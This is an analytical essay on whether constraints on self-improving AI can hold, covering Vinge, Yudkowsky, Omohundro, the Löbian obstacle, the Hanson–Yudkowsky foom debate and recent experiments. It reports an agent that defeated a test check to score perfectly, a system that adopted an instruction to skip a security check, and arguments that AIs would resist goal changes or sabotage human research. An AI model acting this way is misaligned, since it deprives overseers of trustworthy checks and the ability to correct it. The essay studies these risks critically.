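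Vinge published two versions of the essay in 1993, and they differ on this point. In the version for a NASA symposium that March, he identified the rules as Asimov's Laws. In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, these laws require every robot to avoid harming people, obey orders and protect itself, in that order of priority. Vinge called the Asimov dream a wonderful one. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities that could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. He added "whatever that means" in brackets after "safe", his only hint that the rules might be hard to write.

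A slightly changed version appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that winter. In *Technological Singularity*, which seems to be the magazine text, Vinge (1993) cut the slave and Asimov from the argument, though he listed Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround" as further reading. The rules now had to be strict enough to be "effective" instead of "safe". He also made the confinement example vaguer by having the prisoner come up with "a way to escape" instead of helpful advice. The NASA version is more informative on both points, because the advice shows why the keepers' own decisions matter and the slave shows what people would lose if they could not have rules that work.

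"Runaround" is about a problem with rules that Vinge didn't discuss. A robot on Mercury receives a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. Its makers had given it an unusually strong instinct for self-protection because it was expensive. The weak order and the strong instinct balance, so the robot follows all its rules but circles the selenium pool without bringing any back. The rules fail because the robot's makers didn't foresee how they would combine, which can happen even when a robot is no cleverer than its makers.

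Vinge assumes that safety always reduces ability, and that the loss is large enough to affect what people choose. Neither is always true. Good brakes make it possible to drive a car faster, and most people who buy a calculator would not pay extra for one that sometimes ignored their instructions. Drexler's limited assemblers couldn't copy themselves, but customers who wanted running shoes would hardly notice that restriction.

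The argument is stronger when rivals compare their machines. If safety rules cut the slave's ability from 1,000 times its owner's to 100 times, a payroll office would probably still be happy with it, but an army whose enemy had the unrestricted version would not.

But an unrestricted machine is an advantage only if its owner can use it, and Vinge thought that it would not be anybody's tool. In that case, the army that gave up its rules would face a second opponent. Vinge could reply that competitors might not believe this, or that every small step towards the dangerous machine except the last gives them an advantage. Both replies are plausible, but they make the argument depend on people misjudging the danger or being unable to stop in time.

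### Laws against building it

Vinge expected governments to fail if they tried to remove the competition by law, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In the NASA version he mentioned the novel *Dune*, in which the law forbids making a machine in the form of a human mind, but he cut this from the later version as well.

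The argument about rules depends on the argument that governments could not enforce a worldwide ban. If they could, they could presumably also make every developer use the same safety rules, and nobody would lose out by adopting them. Neither argument depends on superhumanity. Both are about how people behave when a technology is valuable, and they would apply equally to a dangerous chemical process that saved factories money.

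Vinge gave no examples of bans that had failed, so his argument rests on how plausible the incentives sound. How well a ban works would depend on how easy the technology is to hide and how many people could build it. He also moved quickly from saying that a ban would not last to saying that it would only change who came first. Drexler and his colleagues agreed that somebody would eventually escape regulation, but they thought regulation was still worth having because it would delay the technology. If a ban delayed a superhuman machine by ten years, its builders might have better safeguards by then. Vinge did not show that the delay would be too short to be useful or that it would let much worse people build the machine first, and his conclusion needs one of these to be true.

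Vinge thought people could not prevent the Singularity, but they would be the ones to start it and could choose conditions that made it less harmful. He compared this to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and admitted that the right nudge may not be clear. The critics pointed out in 1998 that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, because choosing between starting points requires some prediction of where they lead.

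### Improving the keepers

Vinge hoped that one such nudge might be intelligence amplification, in his narrow sense of people and computers working together. He thought it was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind and developers could improve one without first working out what a mind is. He believed a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

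Vinge's suggestions were mostly practical. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and he wanted decision-making software that took guidance from its users as well as giving it. He thought the internet was making the fastest progress and might lead to the Singularity first. He also discussed direct links to the brain, where even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients who otherwise had to communicate through menus. The optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but using it would require an enormous web of very precisely placed electrodes.

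If the strength claim is true, one possible answer is to make the keepers more capable by amplifying human intelligence. Vinge thought that, at best, humans would become their own successors, and their memory of where they came from would temper any injustice. But keeping up would be difficult. A person whose software did most of the thinking would still have to read and judge the result with a human brain, and would be the slowest part of the team. If the software also grew much more capable than the person, the person would have the same problem constraining it as any other keeper.

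Vinge had hoped that his discussion would turn up some clearly safer approaches, but he admitted that it had not. He was sure only that the proposals might give people more options. One of his early readers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an improved human.

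Even success might not preserve what people valued about themselves. Vinge thought a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, and he wondered what fellow feeling the later mind could have with its earlier self. An amplified human keeper might therefore stop caring about the people it was supposed to protect, which is also the worry about misaligned machines.

### If it never happens

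In 1993, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If it never arrived, he wrote, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people had been unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. There would be some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up".

Vinge returned to the subject in a February 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). He suggested that one plausible reason the Singularity might not happen was that people would never work out how to write the software. Ambitious projects would fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money could disguise it. Demand for advanced hardware would then fall, since nobody could use it properly, and manufacturers would slow down even without having reached any physical limit. Research into new materials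 would eventually stagnate too, partly for lack of better computers. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the Singularity had got to.

This reverses Good's self-improvement loop, in which better machines help make better machines. Poor software leads to slower hardware, which holds back the research that might have helped. The 1998 critics had suggested a less dramatic way for the loop to fail. Computers had made engineers far more productive for decades, but chips had not improved any faster as a result, because the remaining design problems had become harder. In that case, progress continues at a steady rate and premise 2 fails without a collapse.

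When he gave the talk, Vinge still regarded the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. He thought people would still face nuclear weapons and environmental threats without it, and he considered a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War "very plausible".

Vinge saw one possible comfort if progress slowed, which was that people might begin to catch up with their technology. He quoted "Edelson's Law", according to which the number of important insights that nobody is having increases exponentially with time, and he blamed this on technology advancing too quickly for human minds. He also suggested that people might have time to redo a century of bad software, but added "Yeah, right" to show his doubt that they would do it properly.

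## 2001 to 2026: whether goals and rules survive self-modification

Vinge expected people to leave safety rules out of their machines because the rules would reduce the machines' abilities too much. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) objected to built-in rules on different grounds, arguing that a machine able to redesign itself would not keep them. If he was right, developers have to give the machine goals that lead it to behave well of its own accord, and those goals also have to survive the redesigns.

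### Rules that nothing would restore

Yudkowsky was writing about a "seed AI", a system that people design to improve itself until it far exceeds them. It could change any part of its own program, so each feature would have to survive many rounds of redesign. A fast sorting algorithm would survive because fast sorting helps with almost any goal. If somebody replaced it with a slower one, the system would eventually work out a fast one again. But if a rule that conflicted with the system's goals disappeared, the system would have no reason to restore it. It would also have some reason to remove such a rule if the rule got in the way.

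Yudkowsky gave the example of code that makes an AI believe the sky is green and ignore all contrary evidence. A simple system would go on believing it, but a more sophisticated one would eventually notice the anomaly and correct it. Developers could add a rule against changing the code, but that rule would need protection as well. He called this the "Adversarial Swamp", in which developers have to treat every gain in the system's intelligence as a threat.

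His alternative was to give the system the goal of being "Friendly", which roughly means benefiting people and not harming them. A Friendly system would accept safeguards for its own reasons. It would presumably recommend them for any other new AI because that AI was untested, and if it judged itself by the same standard, it would recommend them for itself too. The safeguards would then depend on its agreement, and he warned, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

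The argument assumes a system that understands its own goals and can rewrite them at will. Yudkowsky made this assumption deliberately, as an engineer might design a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. He listed neural networks that cannot understand or skilfully edit themselves as an easier case, and today's language models are closer to that. A model can't look through its billions of weights and delete a rule, but it can help write the training code and data for its successor, which won't have the rule unless somebody trains the rule in again.

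### Making the rule part of the goal

The LessWrong forum discussion *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* used an imaginary machine to test the case against rules. The machine tries to make as many paperclips as possible, but a rule limits it to 10,000 a day. It could get round the limit by making giant paperclips that later break up into small ones.

One contributor compared two businessmen who owe half their earnings in tax. The first wants only money, so the tax is a constraint on him and he looks for a tax shelter. The second also wants to pay his taxes, because they help his country, so paying them is part of his goal and he ignores the shelter. Other contributors suggested making restrictions part of the machine's goal too, for example by giving it credit for only the first ten paperclips it makes each day, or by having it consult people about any plan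 that seems implausibly valuable.

This is a good reply to the claim that a machine will treat every safeguard as an obstacle. But people still have to choose the right goal. A machine with a daily production limit might kill everybody to protect its future production, or spend unlimited resources checking that it had not exceeded the limit. If the ancient Romans had written a list of prohibitions for a machine, they probably would not have prohibited slavery. Putting a rule into the goal removes the motive for evading it, but may make mistakes in the rule much harder to correct.

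### Why a system would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A system's utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. Suppose a robot values only chess. It could change its program to play better, which would improve every later game. It could also change its program to value draughts, but it would then play less chess. The robot would judge that change by its current utility function, so it would reject it. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, the robot would also resist anyone else's attempt to make the change.

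*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes three exceptions, in which a system might change its own utility function. The function might reward the system for having a different one, though nobody is likely to build such a system. A system short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use. A system might also add a desire for revenge and reveal it to its enemies, because a credible threat could deter them. The 2013 version adds that a system might accept a partial change to avoid something worse, such as being shut down.

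In the talk, Omohundro also considered two ways to stop a system from improving itself: denying it access to its own code, or making it averse to changing itself. He thought an intelligent system would treat both as problems to solve. It could leave its own code alone and build a second program to do the forbidden work.

If he is right about goals, a system with a good goal would keep it through every round of self-improvement and pursue it more competently each time. That would be a serious exception to premise 3, since this constraint would become more effective as the system became more capable. But a system with a bad goal would protect it just as competently, including from developers who had noticed their mistake.

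All this assumes that the system has a consistent goal. Omohundro argued that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles and never be better off. He thought a self-improving system would therefore look for such inconsistencies and remove them, but his argument doesn't show which of the conflicting preferences it would keep.

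### Which agents leave their goals alone

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument and looked for cases where it fails. At each step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. They deliberately exaggerated its powers by letting it make any modification at any time.

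They give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the highest possible value, 1. Suppose (these figures are invented) that it has ten games left and would average 0.6 points a game if it tried to win, but would score nothing if it stopped trying. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it judges the future:

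| How the agent judges the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| By its present goal, assuming it will play as before | 6 | 6 | Has no preference |
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it will stop trying | 6 | 0 | Keeps it |

Only the agent in the last row has a reason to leave its goal alone. It maximises the expected value of u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are its history up to each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Every term uses the agent's present utility function, u₁, even though the agent may have a different one by that step. The agent must also predict the later histories correctly, including the effects of its own modifications.

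Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current goals. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one best plan for such an agent leaves its goals alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that every best plan essentially does, which is more useful for safety because it rules out best plans that substantially change the goals. The agent can still make changes that leave its behaviour much the same, such as running faster.

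"Harmless" is a narrow claim, because an agent that starts with a terrible goal will keep it. The theorem concerns an ideal agent with an explicit utility function, which developers can't simply write into a language model. But it shows that whether an agent keeps its goals depends on its design, and that a very capable agent with the wrong design could abandon them.

### The Löbian obstacle

The agent in this model can work out the consequences of changing itself. A real system might have to judge a successor that reasoned better than it did. It could insist on proof, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) showed why proof is hard to get. An agent "tiles" itself, according to the glossary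 entry *Tiling agents*, when it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same, and so on. The difficulty arises like this:

1. Agent A acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of reasoning.
2. A considers building agent B, which would follow the same policy and also use T. A can't check all of B's actions in advance, because it doesn't know what situations B will meet or what proofs B will find.
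3. A therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever B proves safe is safe. To provide one, T would have to prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for every statement P about safety.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P itself.
5. If T proved the guarantee for every P, it would therefore prove every P, including "pressing this button is safe" and "pressing this button is not safe". Its proofs would be worthless.
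6. A can get the guarantee if B uses a weaker system than T. But B's successor would then need a weaker system still.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", and add "P is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove P. This is equivalent to proving that the new axiom causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

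The weakening in step 6 removes one axiom per generation. Let T₁ be T plus an axiom that T's proofs are correct, let T₂ be T₁ plus an axiom that T₁'s proofs are correct, and so on up to T₁₀. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉. The tenth successor uses T, and any further successor would have to give up part of T itself.

This doesn't show that B is dangerous, because every proof in T may be correct even though A can't prove that. The obstacle arises even if B is an exact copy of A, so it doesn't depend on B being cleverer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder problem, in which a system has to build a more intelligent successor that is still trustworthy and helpful. The builder may not fully understand its own goals, so it could fail even if the successor had no hostile aims.

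### Ways round the obstacle

The 2013 paper already offered partial repairs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of them. In both, an endless series of agents can each justify activating the next, and no agent's ability to prove things falls below a fixed level. Other researchers changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that remain consistent.

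Another way to avoid the obstacle is to stop requiring proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

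The obstacle therefore prevents an agent from meeting a very strict standard of trust, but it gives little reason to think that self-improvement must stop or that goals must decay. An agent that relaxes the standard still accepts some risk with each generation. If each generation had an independent 0.1% chance of losing the original goal, the chance of losing it within a hundred generations would be about 10%.

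### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argued that an AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable AI as people do. He notes that "fear" can be a metaphor, since the argument requires only that AIs act as if they had goals. If less capable minds cannot constrain much more capable ones, as the Singularity argument claims, an AI can't count on constraining its successor. An AI that protects its goals may therefore decline to build a more capable one, rather than start a runaway.

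Salib doubts that an AI could preserve its goals by copying them into its successor. Suppose developers train an AI with a scoring program that rewards it for making paperclips. The AI makes them by bending metal, and it may come to value the bending itself, much as evolution selected people for reproduction and they came to value food and sex. If it trains a successor with the same scoring program, the successor may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips but would be a failure by the first AI's standards.

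An AI can learn a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they have seen it in simple systems. In one experiment, an AI had to collect keys to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained where keys were scarce, and when it was moved to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. To pass on the goals it had actually learned to a successor, an AI would first have to find them among billions of numbers, which people can't do reliably either.

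Salib expects AI systems to become able to recognise this danger first, then to improve themselves, and only later to align a successor with their own goals. Improving AI seems to require all the understanding needed to see the risk, and more. There also seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

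Building a successor could be a more attractive gamble than the argument allows. Suppose the successor would be 100 times as effective as its maker and had a 5% chance of sharing its maker's goal. If the maker cared only about the expected result, building the successor would be worth five times as much as carrying on alone. The maker would also have less to lose if it expected people to replace it anyway, and Salib himself thinks people would probably stop running obsolete models.

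His argument also applies only to systems that try to preserve their goals. The agent in the first row of the chess table would readily become something else, and a system with no model of its own goals would have nothing to protect. Salib accepts that people could use such systems to improve AI and calls this a serious danger, but he doesn't count it as self-improvement. Most of this debate uses a broader definition that does count it, since an AI system need only help build a better one.

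The biggest problem with this objection is that people are ordering the improvements. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI past human ability themselves, and suggests that AI systems might cooperate to stop them, for example by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. That might prevent a runaway, but only if the systems had already escaped human control, because systems whose constraints were working would do the research they were told to do. The objection is a good reason to doubt that an AI would start a runaway on its own, but a much weaker reason to expect that no runaway will happen.

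### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experiment by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025), shows that a system can improve itself while doing little to protect its goals. Like the Gödel machine, it rewrites its own code, but it relies on tests instead of proofs. The researchers began with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit files. In each round, the procedure chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied records of its failures and edited its own code. The new version then attempted a set of programming tasks, and it joined the archive if it could still edit code.

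After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways to compare several attempted solutions. Results were worse when the agent making the changes never improved, which is some evidence for premise 2. But the language model stayed the same, so the agents were improving only the software around it.

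Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, count the system among those that have begun to approach recursive self-improvement. Their demanding standard requires the component that makes the improvements to use its gains to help produce its own next improvement. They found that robot studies have not yet isolated any gains due to recursion.

The researchers also tried to use the procedure to stop some agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. They wrote a check to detect these claims and rewarded agents that passed it. One agent got a perfect score by removing information that the check relied on, although its instructions told it not to. The false claims remained, but the check could no longer detect them. The researchers discovered this because they had kept a record of every change.

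This looks like Omohundro's prediction that a system will treat barriers as problems to solve, but it doesn't require an agent with a goal to protect. The procedure favoured high scores, and defeating the check was one way to get them. The agent wasn't cleverer than the researchers. They had left part of the check where the agent could edit it, which a better design could avoid. The case is evidence that selection can weaken a badly placed constraint, but it is little evidence of how well a separate check would hold.

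### Limits of automatic checks

Even a check that the system cannot edit has limits. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied gates, programs that automatically accept or reject each proposed update. They proved that no gate can always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and rejecting everything else. For any gate, somebody could write an update that runs the gate on its own code, then fails at its task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so either decision would be wrong. The result also holds for gates that make random choices and only have to be right two-thirds of the time on each update.

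A gate can still be perfectly safe if it rejects enough good updates, as one that rejects every update would be. The theorem therefore implies a trade-off between safety and progress. Vinge's worry about competition applies here, because competition could push developers to favor progress.

In practice, developers limit how long each test runs and how many updates they consider. Moser and colleagues show that, with these limits, a gate can find an update that improves the score on the limited test whenever one exists. But they also construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true performance. For example, a one-hour test can't detect a fault that appears in the second hour.

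### Whether trained values carry over

Developers of language models train them on examples, rather than writing their goals as utility functions, and hope that they behave well in situations the examples didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that this can work. They trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. On a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell almost to zero. Training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved results on the test but not in separate audits.

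Jack Lindsey (December 2026) was less encouraging when he wrote about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. He said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier paper, which shows what some of the better methods can achieve, because Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out.

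Both are about whether one model behaves consistently in different situations. Recursive self-improvement also requires good values to pass from one model to the next, and the evidence on that is thinner. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which harmless-looking additional training weakened a model's safety. It also describes an experiment on a system that can rewrite its own method of improvement. Researchers gave the system misleading practice tasks, and it adopted a standing instruction to skip a security check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks. As with Thompson's compiler, removing the original cause did not remove the flaw, which persisted through further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

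Gong and colleagues cite research in which hidden bad behaviour survived safety training, and in which a model passed on a trait through training data that did not visibly mention it. Researchers often set out to find failures like these, and far fewer have tried to measure how long good behaviour lasts, so these findings do not show that bad traits last longer than good ones.

Hardly anybody has tested whether safeguards survive a long series of revisions. Gong and colleagues call it an open question whether protections that work in one version survive many updates of different kinds. They also warn that a change in behaviour after one round of training does not establish that behaviour drifts over many rounds. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that reuse their own improvement methods focus more on gains in capability than on whether constraints survive and people can still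 intervene.

Pu and colleagues propose running a system forward twice from the same starting point and on equal budgets, once with its old method of improvement and once with the revised one. Adding safety tests after each update could show whether the revised method had weakened a constraint or whether the constraint would have weakened anyway. Such experiments would have to be long to be reassuring. If a safeguard survived 100 updates without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3% per update, which would give the safeguard about an even chance of lasting 23 updates.

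## 2008 to 2024: objections to a sudden intelligence explosion

The speed claim requires an AI system's abilities to grow quickly, whether or not the system keeps its goals. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how quickly they would grow in a series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which a single AI would go from modest ability to far greater ability than anything else within weeks or hours. Other critics objected to the idea over the next sixteen years. But constraints can fall behind without anything as sudden as a foom, so a good objection to the foom may not refute the speed claim.

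### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the process until it can undercut most industries. He pointed out that such cycles of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

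The nearest thing to a real UberTool was Douglas Engelbart's research team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, linked text and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everybody else but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He later compared minds to cities. Nobody has a theory that would make a new city vastly better than New York all at once, because a city works well by getting many details right.

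Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the brains that designed the tools. Better tools helped the team work but did not change those brains. He thought the same was true of writing and science. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the designer, so he considered past economic growth a poor guide to what it would do.

This is a real difference, but it doesn't show how large the gains would be. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and leaving it just able to find the next, would multiply its effectiveness by about a million. He thought an unimportant machine would need closer to sixty doublings to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would take some years to reach a critical point. After that, he said, it would have to become between a hundred and a million times more capable before it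 could build things molecule by molecule, and more growth would follow. Twenty doublings would be enough for that middle stage, so much of the disagreement is about whether such a series of insights exists.

By 2008, Hanson had doubted a sudden intelligence explosion for a decade. *Re: Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1998) quotes a message in which he argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page. Anyone who understood the page would then be nearly as good at programming AI as anyone else, which he took to be plainly untrue. In 2008 he added that AI researchers kept rearranging a few old designs while their systems had far too little knowledge.

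Yudkowsky's best evidence came from evolution. A human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a similar design, but people can do vastly more with it. Natural selection also didn't seem to need exponentially more time for each further gain in intelligence. He expected returns to diminish eventually, but not until well past the human level, because human thinking has so many visible flaws to correct. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. That is a good answer to the point about flaws, but the evolutionary evidence is harder to dismiss. Still, it concerns how intelligence reached the human level and is a weak guide to progress beyond it.

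Neither man foresaw how AI would develop. Hanson expected computer emulations of human brains to come first, and he had some hope for Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless and expected a well-designed mind to need little data. Language models then acquired their knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text. Hanson was right about how much knowledge mattered, though nobody got it into a machine by typing in statements, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

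### One system or a whole economy

Hanson said his main disagreement was over locality, meaning whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. If AI developers share standards, copy one another and buy each other's components, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project doing so. Yudkowsky thought this missed a more serious problem, which was that AIs as a group might leave people behind. He wrote that this is much harder to argue against than the possibility of AIs leaving each other behind.

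Hanson's own forecast supports Yudkowsky's point. He thought the world economy might one day double every week to every month. At one doubling a month, a safety law that took a year to pass would come into force in an economy about 4,000 times as large as when work on the law began. His objection is therefore about who would lead the explosion, and it does little to answer Yudkowsky's claim about speed.

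Hanson answered the strength claim by arguing that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, so they would hesitate to destroy those institutions by attacking people. He also wanted developers to prove, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for plausible harm, as he thought the owners of pit bulls should. Insurers who feared a large claim would test for dangers and slow development when necessary. These constraints rely on AIs and insurers having something to lose, and don't require people to outwit the machines.

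Yudkowsky replied that AIs could inspect each other's code and would have no trouble agreeing to cut people out of the legal system. Hanson thought it would be hard to do this without weakening everyone else's protection. But many societies have enforced property rights among citizens while denying them to slaves. Insurance is also limited, because an insurer cannot pay for a disaster that destroys it. It would work best for harms that are serious but leave the courts functioning.

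Late in the debate, Yudkowsky said that a foom lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects had kept secrets for two years before. By this stage they were arguing about how much warning people would have as much as about speed. Two years would be enough time for an inspector who already had access to the laboratory and the power to close it to act, but probably not for a government that first had to pass a law creating the inspector.

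### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to state the dispute in a form that evidence could settle. An AI can spend its intelligence on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which give it more intelligence to spend. He called the yield from doing this the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and he set out three cases:

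| Case | What happens to reinvested gains | What it would mean for constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Each round yields much less than the last, and progress soon dies away | People have plenty of time to revise them |
| Combustion | AIs gradually speed up the growth of the whole economy | Change is unprecedented, but people have some chance to react |
| Explosion | One system reinvests its gains quickly and leaves everything else behind | People probably have to get them right beforehand |

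Yudkowsky attributed the middle case to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.

Chalmers's 2010 proportionality thesis is about these returns. It holds that more intelligence brings proportionally more ability to design intelligence. Yudkowsky quotes Chalmers's more careful wording from 2012, which is limited to "systems of certain class" and gives an amount: an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If that holds, the gains never shrink. But the premise doesn't specify how long each gain takes, so the process could still be slow.

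Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear reactor shows how the same return can produce growth at very different speeds, although he warned against treating it as an analogy. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite in which each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 more. The reaction doubled in strength every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. He had time because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to reach 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to shut it down.

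Someone who accepts Chalmers's premise could also believe that each round of self-improvement will take long enough for people to check the results, because it takes time to build chip factories and train new systems.

Yudkowsky also explained where the example breaks down. Fermi controlled the pile with a neutron-absorbing rod, and uranium doesn't push the rod back out. An AI that wants to improve itself might try to get around its controls. This is the strength claim, and an estimate of the returns wouldn't settle it.

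Yudkowsky imagined an AI that predicted protein structures near the end of an intelligence explosion, after it had improved itself enormously. DeepMind largely achieved this in 2020 with AlphaFold, an AI system that did not redesign itself. A constraint on a dangerous ability may therefore become obsolete even if the returns on reinvestment are low.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher, went further than Hanson in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He described a brain as one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture. He thought our surroundings now limit our intelligence more than our brains do, and that much of this intelligence is stored in civilisation. If so, a better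 brain would achieve little by itself, just as a physicist with a brilliant idea about a new particle still has to wait for somebody to build the accelerator.

Chollet also saw science as a self-improving process that people can already observe. Scientists invent instruments and methods that help later scientists, and research gets far more people and money than it used to, but in his view progress has stayed roughly steady. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expected intelligence to increase at the same linear pace as AI and civilisation advance.

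Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017). Chollet had mocked people who treat intelligence as a superpower that lets its owner reshape the world. Yudkowsky called this a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. The comparison works because chimpanzees can live among the same libraries and laboratories as people and still not do any science, which shows that brains matter as well as surroundings. He added that programs for the board game Go had recently improved rapidly without redesigning themselves, so rapid progress doesn't always need the self-improvement loop that Chollet criticized.

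The essay also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says, roughly, that no method of solving problems beats any other when you average over every possible problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and objected to Chollet's use of it because it is about random problems. The world isn't a random collection of problems, since someone designing a faster chip can rely on the same laws of physics every time.

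The argument from science is stronger, and it is a direct objection to the speed claim. If AI advanced at a steady pace, people could measure it and plan their checks around it. But the steady pace of past science is hard to interpret, because people did all the research and nobody can double the number of trained physicists in a month. The number of machines doing research could grow much faster. By 2026 researchers had also measured a speed-up in AI research, which counts against Chollet's forecast.

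Steady progress wouldn't refute the strength claim, since a machine that keeps improving at a constant rate will still overtake its keepers. Chollet's point about surroundings is more useful here. If a mind can do little without instruments and other people, its keepers can limit its abilities by limiting its access to them. Today's language models weaken this argument somewhat, because they have absorbed much of what civilisation has written down before anybody confines them.

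### A slightly weaker system first

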